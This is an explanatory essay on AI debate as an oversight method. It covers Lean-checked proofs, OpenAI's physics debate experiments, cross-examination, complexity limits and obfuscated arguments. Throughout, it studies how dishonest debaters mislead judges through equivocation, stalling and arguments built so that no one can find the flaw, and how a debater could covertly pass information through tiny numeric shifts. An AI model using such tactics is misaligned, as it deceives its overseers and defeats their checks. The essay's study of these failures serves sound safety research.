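Forecasting questions, such as whether it will rain in Lisbon next 1 March, have definite answers, but no argument can establish them beforehand. A meteorologist can still have good reason to say 30 per cent, and debaters can examine that figure by asking how often it has rained on that date and whether this winter is unusual. Rain on 1 March wouldn't show that 30 per cent was wrong, because checking such figures takes a long series of forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if about three in ten of the days they rate at 30 per cent turn out wet, and likewise for their other figures.

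A story about the future is a poor substitute for such a figure. Alice can describe a plausible sequence of weather systems that ends in rain. Irving and colleagues suggest that Bob could reply with an equally plausible sequence that ends in sunshine, which is evidence that such stories can't settle the question. But Bob could also make this reply dishonestly, when Alice's story really is typical.

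### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics has the strictest form of provability. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Checking takes so many steps that people generally leave it to a program, and the most popular one among mathematicians is Lean.

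In November 2026, OpenAI released a Lean-checked disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns paths along the edges of flat-sided shapes in many dimensions. Hirsch originally asked whether n − d edges are always enough to get from one corner to any other on a shape with n faces in d dimensions. They are enough for a cube, which has six faces in three dimensions and whose opposite corners are three edges apart. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, recounts that Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010 and that attention then shifted to the weaker polynomial version, that the number of edges needed never exceeds some fixed polynomial in n and d. Some researchers expected this to be true and others false, but most wouldn't have bet either way. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, recalls running an online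 collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove it.

The conjecture was already false in 2010, but nobody had a strong reason to think so, and no debater could have supplied the argument against it. Looking at examples would have been hopeless. According to an AI model that Huiberts consulted, the smallest shape in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, which is a 1 followed by ten billion billion zeros. Nobody could write out the corners of such a shape, but a computer can check every step of the proof.

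Friedman's essay draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who resists every claim until forced to accept it. Friedman regards Lean as a mechanised version of the skeptic. In practice, Lean differs greatly from the judge of a debate, who checks one step and relies on the debaters to find the right one. Lean checks every step, so nobody has to know where a flaw might be.

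The machine checks the proof, but people can rely on the result without following the argument themselves. Huiberts hadn't looked at the Hirsch proof but believed it because it came with a Lean certificate. Friedman believes such results too, and says in Proofs and Prompts that this is basically an appeal to authority. The authority is a very good one, so a reader who trusts the certificate has a good reason to believe the theorem.

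Somebody also has to check that the formal statement matches the original question. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line version in Lean can look right but be false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false version as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any proof of it.

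Mismatches also occur in real work. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code by mid-November 2026, about 38 came with code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose relevant definitions alone take up about 5,600 lines. The Xena post reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, some of the most intricate objects in the theorem.

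A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it came from, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. An AI that translates a written argument into Lean can change its meaning so that Lean accepts the result. If the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, the Lean proof establishes it, but the written argument may still be wrong. They found such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

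Debate might help with this last check. Whether code expresses a given theorem can depend on one bad line, such as the forgotten zero, and a debater who finds that line can show it to the judge. Conversely, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using formal proofs within debate. Debaters would have to supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and would debate the fuzzier ones.

### Decisions that rest on judgement

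Few of the questions people most need answered are like the Hirsch conjecture. One sample question in the 2018 proposal is whether to interview a job applicant named Eve, given her résumé. An experienced manager might have a reliable feeling about this but be unable to defend it step by step. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions are like this, with no supporting argument small or robust enough for debate to verify.

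Irving and colleagues had similar worries. Many judgements combine several lines of evidence, while a debate follows one. People constantly reason with concepts that they can't formalise. An advanced AI system might also rely on a method of reasoning that nobody yet understands, and would then have to first convince the judge that the method is sound. They reply, in part, that people may not want answers that nobody can explain. A system that gives such answers may be more capable but less trustworthy, and it could be worth waiting for one that can justify its answers.

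That is reasonable when waiting does little harm. When waiting would do more harm, a debate may still justify a degree of belief. Suppose half of all applicants like Eve do well in the job. Alice says that good employees are three times as likely as bad ones to produce a work sample like Eve's, and twice as likely to receive each of her two glowing references. If these pieces of evidence are independent, the odds in Eve's favour are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 to 1, or about 92 per cent. Bob can dispute any of the three numbers, or their independence. If he shows that one referee copied the other's letter, the second letter adds nothing, and the odds fall to 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent. The judge still has no proof that Eve will do well, but has an estimate that Bob has had a chance to challenge.

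Irving and colleagues describe a general procedure in which one debater sums up the evidence and the other may challenge any part of the summary. They say it works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they aren't sure about other cases. They also propose that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that weak evidence counts as a flaw only if a debater has overstated it. It is uncertain whether judges can handle such debates, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

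The weak spot in the case for Eve is the figure of three. If it is the hunch of someone who has read a thousand work samples, the debate again depends on knowledge that can't be split into steps. But Bob can ask how many of the applicants that person rated highly did well. A judge can check each of those cases, so a debate could establish that the person's hunches deserve trust, even if it couldn't show that any particular hunch is right. This works only if the outcomes of the past cases are known and the new case resembles them.

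A verdict is evidence. If judges pick the right side 80 per cent of the time, whichever side that is, a verdict multiplies the odds on the winning answer by four. That raises an answer's probability from 50 per cent to 80, but from 10 per cent to only about 31, so an answer that started at 10 per cent is still probably false even though it won. But nobody can look up how often judges are right about questions like the origin of Covid-19, which two people debated for a prize.

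## Making debaters commit to what they mean

A debater with a provable answer can still lose if the opponent never says anything definite enough to refute. The OpenAI team ran into this problem in its 2019 physics debates. The debaters, who stood in for AI systems, knew a good deal of physics and argued before judges who knew little.

The puzzles came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. Barnes and colleagues compare the task to hiring a physicist. A layperson who pays the physicist according to how good the answers look will get lazy, incorrect answers. The team wanted rules under which the physicist would earn the most by being right.

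At first, the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time, and online workers judged the transcripts. The workers rushed, so the team switched to able, motivated judges. These judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

The team then aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, and for dishonest debaters to feel at a real disadvantage. The team could notice an advantage that large quickly, so they could keep changing the rules and testing them. Barnes and colleagues did not report a success rate to compare with this target. Their evidence for the rules is mostly the failures they saw and their reasons for thinking that each rule prevents one.

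### How wrong answers survived free discussion

Dishonest debaters often avoided the question. In one debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and added a new question, to stall and change the subject. Judges lost track of which objections each side had dealt with, and the debaters ended up repeating the most compelling parts of their cases.

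Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a more careful reader would not have done much better. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a layperson can't tell which alleged mistake to look into.

Dishonest debaters also won by controlling how the judge approached the problem. They broke it down in the wrong way and then made only true claims. The riddle of the missing dollar works the same way. Three guests pay $30 for a room. The manager sends the porter back with $5, and the porter keeps $2 and gives each guest $1. The guests have now paid $27 and the porter has $2, which makes $29, so where is the other dollar? Every figure is correct, but the $27 already includes the porter's $2, so adding them counts the $2 twice.

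Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking a framework like this than when they presented their own case. The team therefore had each side argue for its own answer and attack the other's, with both writing at the same time.

### Rules for pinning down a dispute

To stop debaters from changing the subject, the team divided the debate into rounds:

1. Each debater supports their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters altogether.
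2. Each raises objections to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
3. A debater who faces an objection either concedes it, which adds it to their argument, or challenges it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.

This is a recursive debate, in which each round moves to one disputed point until the judge can check what is left. It ends when nobody challenges an objection or after a fixed number of rounds. The judge then decides the last dispute, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

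Recursion alone doesn't solve the missing dollar puzzle, because the honest debater has no false claim to pick. So the team added a question available in every round: given the claims made here, which answer is better? If the honest debater chooses it, the next round is about whether it makes sense to add $27 and $2.

The question changed from "is this claim true" to "which answer is better" because truth turned out to be awkward to judge. On AXRP, Barnes gave the example of the claim that the king of France is bald, when France has no king. She acknowledged that "better" brings in the judge's preferences, since a debater can argue that one answer would have better consequences.

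Someone also has to choose which dispute to pursue. The debaters know which mistake is real, while the judge could only guess. But a dishonest debater who controls the choice can keep returning to a pointless question until the debate ends in a draw, and a method that usually ends in a draw is useless. The team's solution was to make debaters give up points to choose. Suppose that a debater loses one point for each choice and gains twenty for exposing a false claim. An honest debater who knows of a flaw six rounds down gives up six points to gain twenty. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument keeps losing points and never finds a flaw. After each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a point to choose. If neither will, the debate ends, and if both will, one of them is picked at random.

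Uncertain claims needed a different way of scoring. Suppose the honest debater correctly says that a claim is 98 per cent likely to be true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99 per cent. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. The team therefore used a proper scoring rule, under which debaters expect to score best by stating the probability they believe. Their rule compares the logarithms of the probabilities that the two debaters gave to the outcome. Over 100 such claims, the dishonest debater gains about 0.03 points on each of the 98 that are true and loses about 7.6 on each of the two that are false, ending up more than 12 points behind.

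Claims can also depend on each other. Suppose the dishonest debater's answer follows from claims A and B together, and the honest debater knows that exactly one of them is false but not which. Giving each a probability of 50 per cent would suggest a 25 per cent chance that both are true. The team had debaters answer later questions on the assumption that the opponent's earlier claims were true, so the honest debater can give A a probability of 50 per cent and B a probability of zero if A is true.

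### One word, two meanings

Recursion made another problem worse, which Barnes and colleagues illustrate with prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight, and the debate narrows to her claim that five of them are at most 10. The true number is four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. Alice says that three primes are at most 5 and that two are between 5 and 10.

If Bob disputes the second claim, Alice says that "between" includes 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If he instead objects that this counts 5 twice, she says that "between" obviously leaves out 5. Splitting a total into parts exposes a false part only if the words describing the parts keep the same meaning throughout.

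Alice picks whichever meaning helps her defend the part Bob has attacked. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

This happened by itself in the iceberg debates, where one dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from a bubble in an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Suppose the ice weighs 900 grams and the bubble, which is under water, holds 200 millilitres of air. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, so the iceberg takes up 900 millilitres below the surface, 700 of ice and 200 of air. After the air has escaped and water has filled the hole, there are 900 millilitres of ice below the surface. The displacement of the ice alone has risen from 700 to 900 millilitres, as the debater said, but the ice and air together displaced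 900 from the start, so nothing spills.

If "displacement" had only two meanings, Bob could ask which one Alice intends before he chooses what to attack. But it could also refer to the air that the iceberg pushes aside, and "weight" has two reasonable meanings here too, because the air buoys up the iceberg very slightly. Defining every term would take more text than the judge has time to read. The judge also can't rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will be ambiguous too.

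### Questioning an earlier copy

Alice can change what she means by a statement because she knows what Bob has attacked. In cross-examination, Bob questions a copy of Alice saved just after she wrote the statement, so the copy doesn't know how the debate continued.

In the iceberg debate, Bob asks the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the ice alone or the ice and the air. The copy can do one of four things:

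- It says the ice alone. Bob then attacks the step from greater displacement to spilling water.
- It says the ice and the air. Bob then attacks the claim that the displacement increases.
- It gives different answers when he asks again. Bob shows the judge both.
- It refuses to say. Bob rephrases the question, and if that fails, he quotes the refusal.

All of this happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the exchanges that a debater chooses to quote. Each question and each answer can be up to 200 characters long. Bob can put the same question to perhaps ten fresh copies of Alice and quote whichever answer he likes. If each copy chooses between two meanings by tossing a coin, the chance that all ten agree is about 1 in 500.

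Ten attempts can also hurt honest debaters. If an honest copy misreads a question one time in ten, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten answers will be wrong, and a dishonest opponent will quote that one. The honest side therefore has to be very consistent, or the judge has to recognise that the wrong answer was a mistake.

Barnes first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need. She told AXRP that this was hopeless, because nobody can foresee everything a hostile opponent will ask. The idea of questioning an earlier version of a debater came from Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. A language model is easy to copy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that one can put the question to the same model with the later messages removed from its input.

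### Teams in place of copies

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so OpenAI's team looked for substitutes. The simpler one was backtracking. If Alice's answer surprises Bob, the debate returns to the round where she made the statement. She confirms what she meant, and Bob may then make different moves. This depends on good faith, since a losing debater could keep demanding to go back.

The other substitute, which the researchers had not yet tried, uses teams of two. Both partners leave the room while Alice and Bob debate. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed her meaning, he issues a challenge. Alice's partner comes in, sees the debate and her notes only up to the original statement, and answers the same question. Bob's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Alice's partner. If the guess is right, Bob's team wins.

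Readers who commented on the work of Barnes and colleagues soon found ways to abuse challenges. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team that thinks it has less than an even chance of persuading the judge should challenge immediately. One reader called this a fatal flaw and wanted groundless challenges to have almost no chance of success. A challenge also passes information to the challenger's partner, who gets to read the whole debate, so a debater with two conflicting answers could use one to show the partner which to pick. Limiting each debate to one challenge would let the dishonest team use it up before the honest team needs it.

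One reader suggested allowing only yes-or-no questions and having the challenger win if the two answers differ. But then Bob could ask an obscure, irrelevant question, like a harder version of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it, and two honest partners might well disagree. Dishonest partners could also agree to say yes to everything, so their answers would never differ. The reader who noticed this second problem proposed reversing the question at random for one of the partners.

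The abstruse question is a problem for AI debaters too, since copies of an honest model may also disagree about falling trees. It is less serious for them because the judge can decide that a contradiction is irrelevant to the dispute, so exposing one doesn't automatically win the debate.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Debate without cross-examination can settle the problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Barnes and colleagues showed that debate with cross-examination can settle the problems in NEXP, for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, so the solution can be exponentially long. NEXP contains PSPACE and is probably much larger.

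For example, the debate might be about whether three colours are enough to colour a map 2^50 countries wide and 2^50 high so that no neighbours match. A short program checks whether any two countries share a border. A colouring is a list of about 10^30 entries, which nobody could write down or read. In an ordinary debate, Alice can say that a colouring exists and, whenever Bob asks about a few countries, make up colours that fit. Halving the map doesn't help, because she would have to state the colours along the dividing line, which runs through about a quadrillion countries.

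With cross-examination, Bob questions copies of Alice saved just after her opening claim. He asks one copy for the colour of one country and another copy for the colour of its neighbour. Neither knows what he asked the other, so the copies can only be sure of avoiding contradictions if they all answer from the same complete colouring. In effect, this commits Alice to 10^30 colours without her writing any of them down. If no valid colouring exists, hers must give two neighbours the same colour, and Bob asks about those. If a valid colouring exists, the copies can all use the first valid one in some fixed order, and Bob will find no error.

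Bob has to know what Alice's copies would answer about every country and then find the one bad pair. Like the PSPACE theorem, the proof assumes unlimited computing power. Barnes told AXRP that real models clearly can't solve arbitrary problems in NEXP, but the hope was that they might have clever shortcuts for some of them.

Bob also needs to predict Alice. One reader objected that two copies of a model won't automatically know each other's plans, because each may spend its effort on its own side of the case. Barnes answered that the debaters would not only be copies but also share activations, the values a model computes internally as it processes text.

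In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a more modest result for debaters with limited computing power. Alice carries out a task in writing, and wherever a step needs human judgement, she states how likely a person is to say yes. In their example, she reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one, stating a 75 per cent chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its method. Bob can stop her at that step. If he does, people rate the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75 per cent.

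If Bob doesn't stop her, a random number determines whether this study is in or out. Both debaters would like to rig that number, so each asks a copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1. They add the two and keep the part after the decimal point, which is random as long as either number was.

The judge checks at most one step, however long the task is. But with the paper's constants, checking that disputed step requires about 20 million ratings, even if the task doesn't magnify errors in human judgement.

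Cross-examination in this protocol still leaves debaters some freedom. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can choose which correct claims to make, how to frame them and in what order. In the caffeine example, Alice could say 75.1 per cent instead of 75 and still be within the allowed error. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can use such tiny shifts to pass the judge information about something else, and that the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The verdict can still be correct. They suggest checking for small errors that persist over many rounds, which limits this trick but makes more work for the judge.

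### Assuming that one side is honest

OpenAI told its judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. A judge can then accept anything both debaters agree on and only has to catch one of them lying, which is much easier than weighing two long arguments about unfamiliar physics.

The assumption may be false, since both debaters could be lying. Barnes and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter if both debaters play their best. Suppose an honest debater beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time. If both debaters lie, at least one wins no more than half the time, and that one would win more often by being honest. So two liars can't both be playing their best, however the judge decides between them.

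During training, however, both models may lie for a long time before either finds a fully honest strategy. If the judge chooses arbitrarily between two liars, a model gains nothing by lying a little less and may never learn to stop. One reader was more hopeful, because the debater who lies more blatantly will usually be caught first. That would reward small improvements, but only if judges punish lies about minor points, even though the liar will immediately call those points irrelevant.

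Cross-examination may also make training unstable. A dishonest debater does best when its copies give the same answers and its opponent can't predict them. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must make the same move but can't agree on one in secret. Anything that helps a player predict a teammate's move also helps the other team predict it. The researchers suspect the game has no equilibrium, in which case training might never converge.

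They were also unsure what a judge should conclude when a debater doesn't challenge a claim. A debater with a 10 per cent chance of winning should raise any objection with a better chance than that, even a weak one. How much a judge can learn from silence therefore depends on how the debaters expect the judge to interpret it.

*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes all existing debate protocols, including cross-examination, as insufficient in some way. Cross-examination can make Alice say exactly what she means, but Bob may still be unable to find the flaw in it, and Alice may not know where it is either. This failure remained even in OpenAI's physics debates.

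## Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories published as a challenge, offering $200,000 for its two prime factors. Nobody claimed the prize before the contest closed, but anyone with a laptop can quickly show that the factors exist.

Testing for a property that all primes have can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If 15 were prime, dividing 2^14 by 15 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 4, so 15 can't be prime, but this doesn't reveal that its factors are 3 and 5. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and works quickly even on numbers with hundreds of digits. Nobody has published a comparably fast way to find the factors of such numbers on an ordinary computer.

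In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano call a false argument obfuscated if it is split into steps so that both sides know a flaw exists but neither can find it. In their example, Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She supports this with two subclaims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X apart from itself. She chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the two subclaims are equally likely to be false.

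Bob has run the test and knows that at least one of them is false. To win, he has to dispute a false one, but he can only guess which it is. If he guesses wrong, he spends the rest of the debate attacking a true statement. If he could always pick a false half, he could repeat the choice until he reached a single number, which would be a factor of RSA-2048.

Bob didn't have this problem when Alice miscounted the primes up to 1,000, because he had counted them himself. Here, his reason for rejecting the whole argument doesn't help him find the flawed part, and neither does cross-examining Alice's copies. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise concludes that the opponent of such an argument can do no better than guess at random.

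The example depends on factoring being hard. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) reports factoring a 270-digit challenge number with the AI model Claude in September 2026, but RSA-2048 is more than twice as long. In late November, Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing rumours that someone had cracked RSA-2048 encryption. *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that no AI lab had confirmed the rumours, and *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim* (Paganini, 2026) reported that there was no public evidence of a break. If Bob had a fast factoring method, he would win this debate, and Alice would need another hard problem.

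### One false step in a thousand

Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe, which uses only logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks some other statement, A, which is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

- (1) A is true.
- (2) If A is true, then F is true.

Together, claims 1 and 2 imply F. In formal logic, an "if–then" statement is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. Since F is false, claim 1 is false when A is false, and claim 2 is false when A is true. So exactly one of the claims is false, and it is equally likely to be either.

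Alice now splits both claims in the same way, using two more statements, B and C, that are also as likely to be true as false:

- (1.1) If B is true, then A is true.
- (1.2) If 1.1 is true, then A is true.
- (2.1) If C is true, then claim 2 is true.
- (2.2) If 2.1 is true, then claim 2 is true.

The first pair implies claim 1 and the second pair implies claim 2. Again, exactly one of the four is false:

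| A | B | C | The false step |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | either | 1.1 |
| false | false | either | 1.2 |
| true | either | true | 2.1 |
| true | either | false | 2.2 |

If the truth of A, B and C is like three separate coin tosses, each step has a one in four chance of being the false one. Alice can keep splitting steps for as long as she likes, and ten levels of splitting give 1,024 final steps, of which 1,023 are true.

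A judge who checks 20 of the steps at random will find the flaw about 2 per cent of the time, so finding nothing wrong is almost no reassurance. If the judge initially thought Alice's argument was equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step, 20 checks that found no error would raise the probability that it is sound from 50 per cent to about 50.5 per cent. The judge would have to check 512 steps to have an even chance of finding the flaw.

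If Bob can find out whether A is true, he knows which half contains the flaw. He can then do the same for B or C, and ten such answers lead him to the false step. Alice's construction therefore needs intermediate claims that are hard to settle, even though a judge can check the final steps. In factoring, for example, anyone can check whether one particular number divides RSA-2048, but it is hard to find out whether any number in an enormous range does.

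### The physics debates

In ordinary language, the method is looser. Alice looks for a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if her answer is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough that assuming it would help her if it were false, and it must sound like something an honest debater would say. She argues that it is true and that it implies her answer, then does the same for each part of that argument. After many repetitions, she either is defending something true or has collected a large number of useful false assumptions.

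"RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X" meets these conditions. So might the perpetual-motion inventor's description of half the gears.

Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They published examples about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree of subquestions, in which the dishonest answers to the lower questions are supposed to imply the dishonest answer above them. At the early branches, they saw no way to tell which half contained the mistake, and they knew no way to find it except by going through the whole tree.

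One reader asked whether the researchers had shown these arguments to other experts to see if those experts could find the flaws. The researchers had not done so systematically and hoped someone would run the experiment. They also warned that people may not be naturally good at building such arguments, so a test with human debaters could underestimate how well the strategy would work for AI systems.

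The evidence from physics consists of arguments that skilled people built on purpose and a few examples from actual debates. In free-form debates, the researchers found it harder to tell how much obfuscation helped, because a dishonest debater could use many other tricks. They didn't report how often judges accepted an obfuscated argument, or how long a physicist new to the argument would need to refute it.

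Brown-Cohen and colleagues nevertheless say that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work, and they suspect that training would tend to produce it in some settings. They may well be right, since training rewards whatever wins debates, but a handful of examples from human debates can't show how often training would produce it.

### Why the judge can't tell

Judges cannot simply reject long arguments, because the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out for comparison were also long. One had around 30 subquestions with less than half of the tree filled in. The debaters' largest disagreement about any final step was between roughly 100 per cent and 96 per cent. To favour the honest side, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

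An honest argument about icebergs had more than 20 subquestions, and only one branch had reached a final step. The honest debater would probably have lost on one of the subquestions and had to rewrite that part to cover all the forces on the iceberg.

Suppose Alice makes a thousand-step argument in each of two debates. Her argument is sound in the first and obfuscated in the second. Bob, who is dishonest in the first debate and honest in the second, says both times that there must be a mistake somewhere but he can't tell where. Alice replies each time that a mistake is very unlikely. The judge checks a few steps in each argument and finds nothing wrong.

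Three rules the judge could adopt for such cases all fail. If the judge accepts an argument until someone finds a flaw, obfuscated arguments win. If the judge rejects an argument whenever the opponent insists that it has a flaw somewhere, a dishonest debater can defeat any long argument without reading it. Declaring a draw lets a dishonest debater avoid losing whenever they like. Buhl and colleagues describe obfuscation as a way of forcing a draw.

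It might help to ask whether an argument matches the debater's actual reasons. Alice's claim that RSA-2048 is prime, for example, doesn't come from having checked two ranges of numbers. But honest debaters also give arguments that differ from their own reasoning. When they spell out their shortcuts for a layperson, the argument can become as long and unnatural as a dishonest one.

A long search that finds no mistake doesn't show that an argument is sound. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody showed that it was flawed until Percy Heawood did in 1890. The theorem is true, but Kempe's argument didn't establish it. Like mathematicians in the 1880s, the judge of a debate may have only an argument that looks right and that nobody has refuted.

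A good reason to expect Bob to have found any flaw would settle the matter. But sometimes no such reason exists, or the honest debater doesn't know whether one does, or knows from long experience that one does but can't explain it to the judge. Barnes and Christiano say that an obfuscated argument causes trouble only in these cases.

### What debaters with limited computing power can support

The results that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, or in NEXP with cross-examination, assume debaters with unlimited computing power. With that much power, Bob could factor RSA-2048 and point to the false half. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real AI systems could use clever shortcuts instead, and could explain just the disputed part to a judge even if the whole explanation was too long to write down.

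By 2020, they thought this had been too optimistic. They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with its own resources. In complexity-theory terms, debaters that run in polynomial time can support only conclusions in the class MA.

MA contains the problems where a "yes" answer has a proof of polynomial length that a polynomial-time checker can verify. The checker may make random choices, as long as the chance of a wrong verdict is small. The letters stand for Merlin, who supplies the proof, and Arthur, who checks it. MA includes NP, where the checker makes no random choices, and many theorists suspect the two are the same. PSPACE contains both and is probably much larger.

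The argument therefore has to be small enough for the debater to check all of it. Debate can still save the judge a lot of work, since an AI system might check a billion steps while a person looks at one. But the system can't show that an argument of 2^1000 steps is sound by debating a thousand of them, because it has no way of knowing that the others are sound. Barnes and Christiano call this a quantitative limitation, and say that the arguments people can trust may have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

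The same problem can arise without a second debater. In a related proposal called iterated amplification, a system answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for copies of itself. If the copies can't answer some of those questions, the final answer may be wrong, and people may not be able to tell a bad split from a good one without working through the entire tree of questions.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives a similar formal result. If the honest opponent in a debate needs only modest computing power, one can turn the debate into an exchange between a single prover and a checker with the same guarantees, roughly because the checker can do the opponent's work itself. The paper uses this result to study whether a debater can keep its evidence secret. Its exchanges can go back and forth, whereas MA allows only one written proof, but in both cases a second debater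 of limited power adds less than one might expect from the PSPACE theorem.

### Debating whether an argument is suspicious

One reader suggested that Bob should argue that nobody could be expected to find a flaw in the kind of argument Alice made, rather than look for the flaw himself.

Barnes and Christiano don't think their own RSA-2048 example would defeat debate. Bob can point out that his argument rests on a test with a proof short enough to read, while Alice's rests on searching a range of numbers too large for anyone to search. If nobody finds a mistake in the proof, that is evidence for it, but nobody would expect to find a factor in Alice's range even if there were one. Judges could learn to reject arguments like hers.

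In physics, the difference is harder to explain. Bob may have only an expert's feeling that Alice's approach is needlessly messy, and a dishonest debater can claim the same feeling about a sound argument. So this reply helps the judge only when Bob can explain what is suspicious.

### Writing everything out

Another reader proposed that both debaters first write out their full arguments in language that the judge understands. Each could then quote the other's text and demand support for any statement that lacked it. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this works and said it was close to how they would expect to run debates in practice. The proposal limits debate to arguments short enough to write down, which is the MA limit again.

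They added that a debate may be unnecessary if there is enough computing power to check every step, because a model trained to imitate a human checker could read both arguments in full. Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 protocol with the caffeine studies, also has a debater write everything out.

How much such a flaw lengthens a debate depends on how much longer an argument becomes when a debater explains it to a person. Suppose an AI system can answer a question in 1,000 steps of its own, each of which takes another 1,000 steps to explain. The full explanation has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice would write down her 1,000 steps and explain only the one that Bob disputes, for a total of 2,000. But if she has guessed some of the answers and Bob can't tell which guess is wrong, she has to explain all 1,000 steps, which takes a million again.

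Few programmers would want to explain their code as thoroughly as debate would require. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a debater who wrote a program would have to document how and why every piece of it works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

### Accepting only arguments that can survive some errors

An obfuscated argument is hard to refute because it can reach a false conclusion with only one false step among many. If a false conclusion required many false steps, the opposing debater could find one by checking steps at random. Barnes and Christiano noted this in 2020, and Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) turned it into a protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*.

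Suppose everyone agrees that a statistical method is justified if most of the 99 papers on it are correct and support it. Alice names 66 that she says are correct and support it. If the method is not justified, at most 49 papers meet both conditions, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing which are false, and have at least a one in four chance of picking a false one.

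If Alice says that only 50 papers support the method, a single false claim could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the protocol, he can instead show that her argument is too sensitive to errors, and she loses immediately.

| Alice's argument | Fewest false claims that could overturn it | Bob's chance of picking one | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support it | 17 of 66 | 26% | 3.9 |
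| 50 of 99 papers support it | 1 of 50 | 2% | 50 |
| All 99 steps must hold | 1 of 99 | 1% | 99 |

The last column gives ρ, Li and colleagues' measure of sensitivity, which is one divided by the chance in the column before it. (For more complicated arguments, Bob may do better by picking some subclaims more often than others, and ρ is then based on his best way of picking.) Whoever sets up the debate chooses the highest ρ they will accept.

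If each paper's claim rests on 99 smaller ones, and each of those on 99 more, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. With a limit of 4, Bob's chance of catching a false answer in one debate is at least 1 in 4 × 4 × 4, or 1 in 64. Running the debate 192 times raises that chance to about 95 per cent, and the judge has to check only 192 of the bottom claims.

This protects the judge even when neither debater knows where the flaws are, but it rejects many correct arguments. In an ordinary mathematical proof, every step has to hold, and the same is true of a program that runs for 2^40 steps. Each halving produces two claims that must both be true, so ρ is only 2. But if a single step is false, Bob's chance of reaching it after 40 random picks is about 1 in 1.1 trillion. The debate about that program worked only because Bob had run it himself.

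Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better unless it uses some further structure in human judgements. If the only way to learn what people would say about a claim is to ask about that claim, then Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρ^d questions, where d is the number of levels in the argument, even if Bob is honest and helps the judge. For arguments where every step must hold, this is as much work as checking the whole argument.

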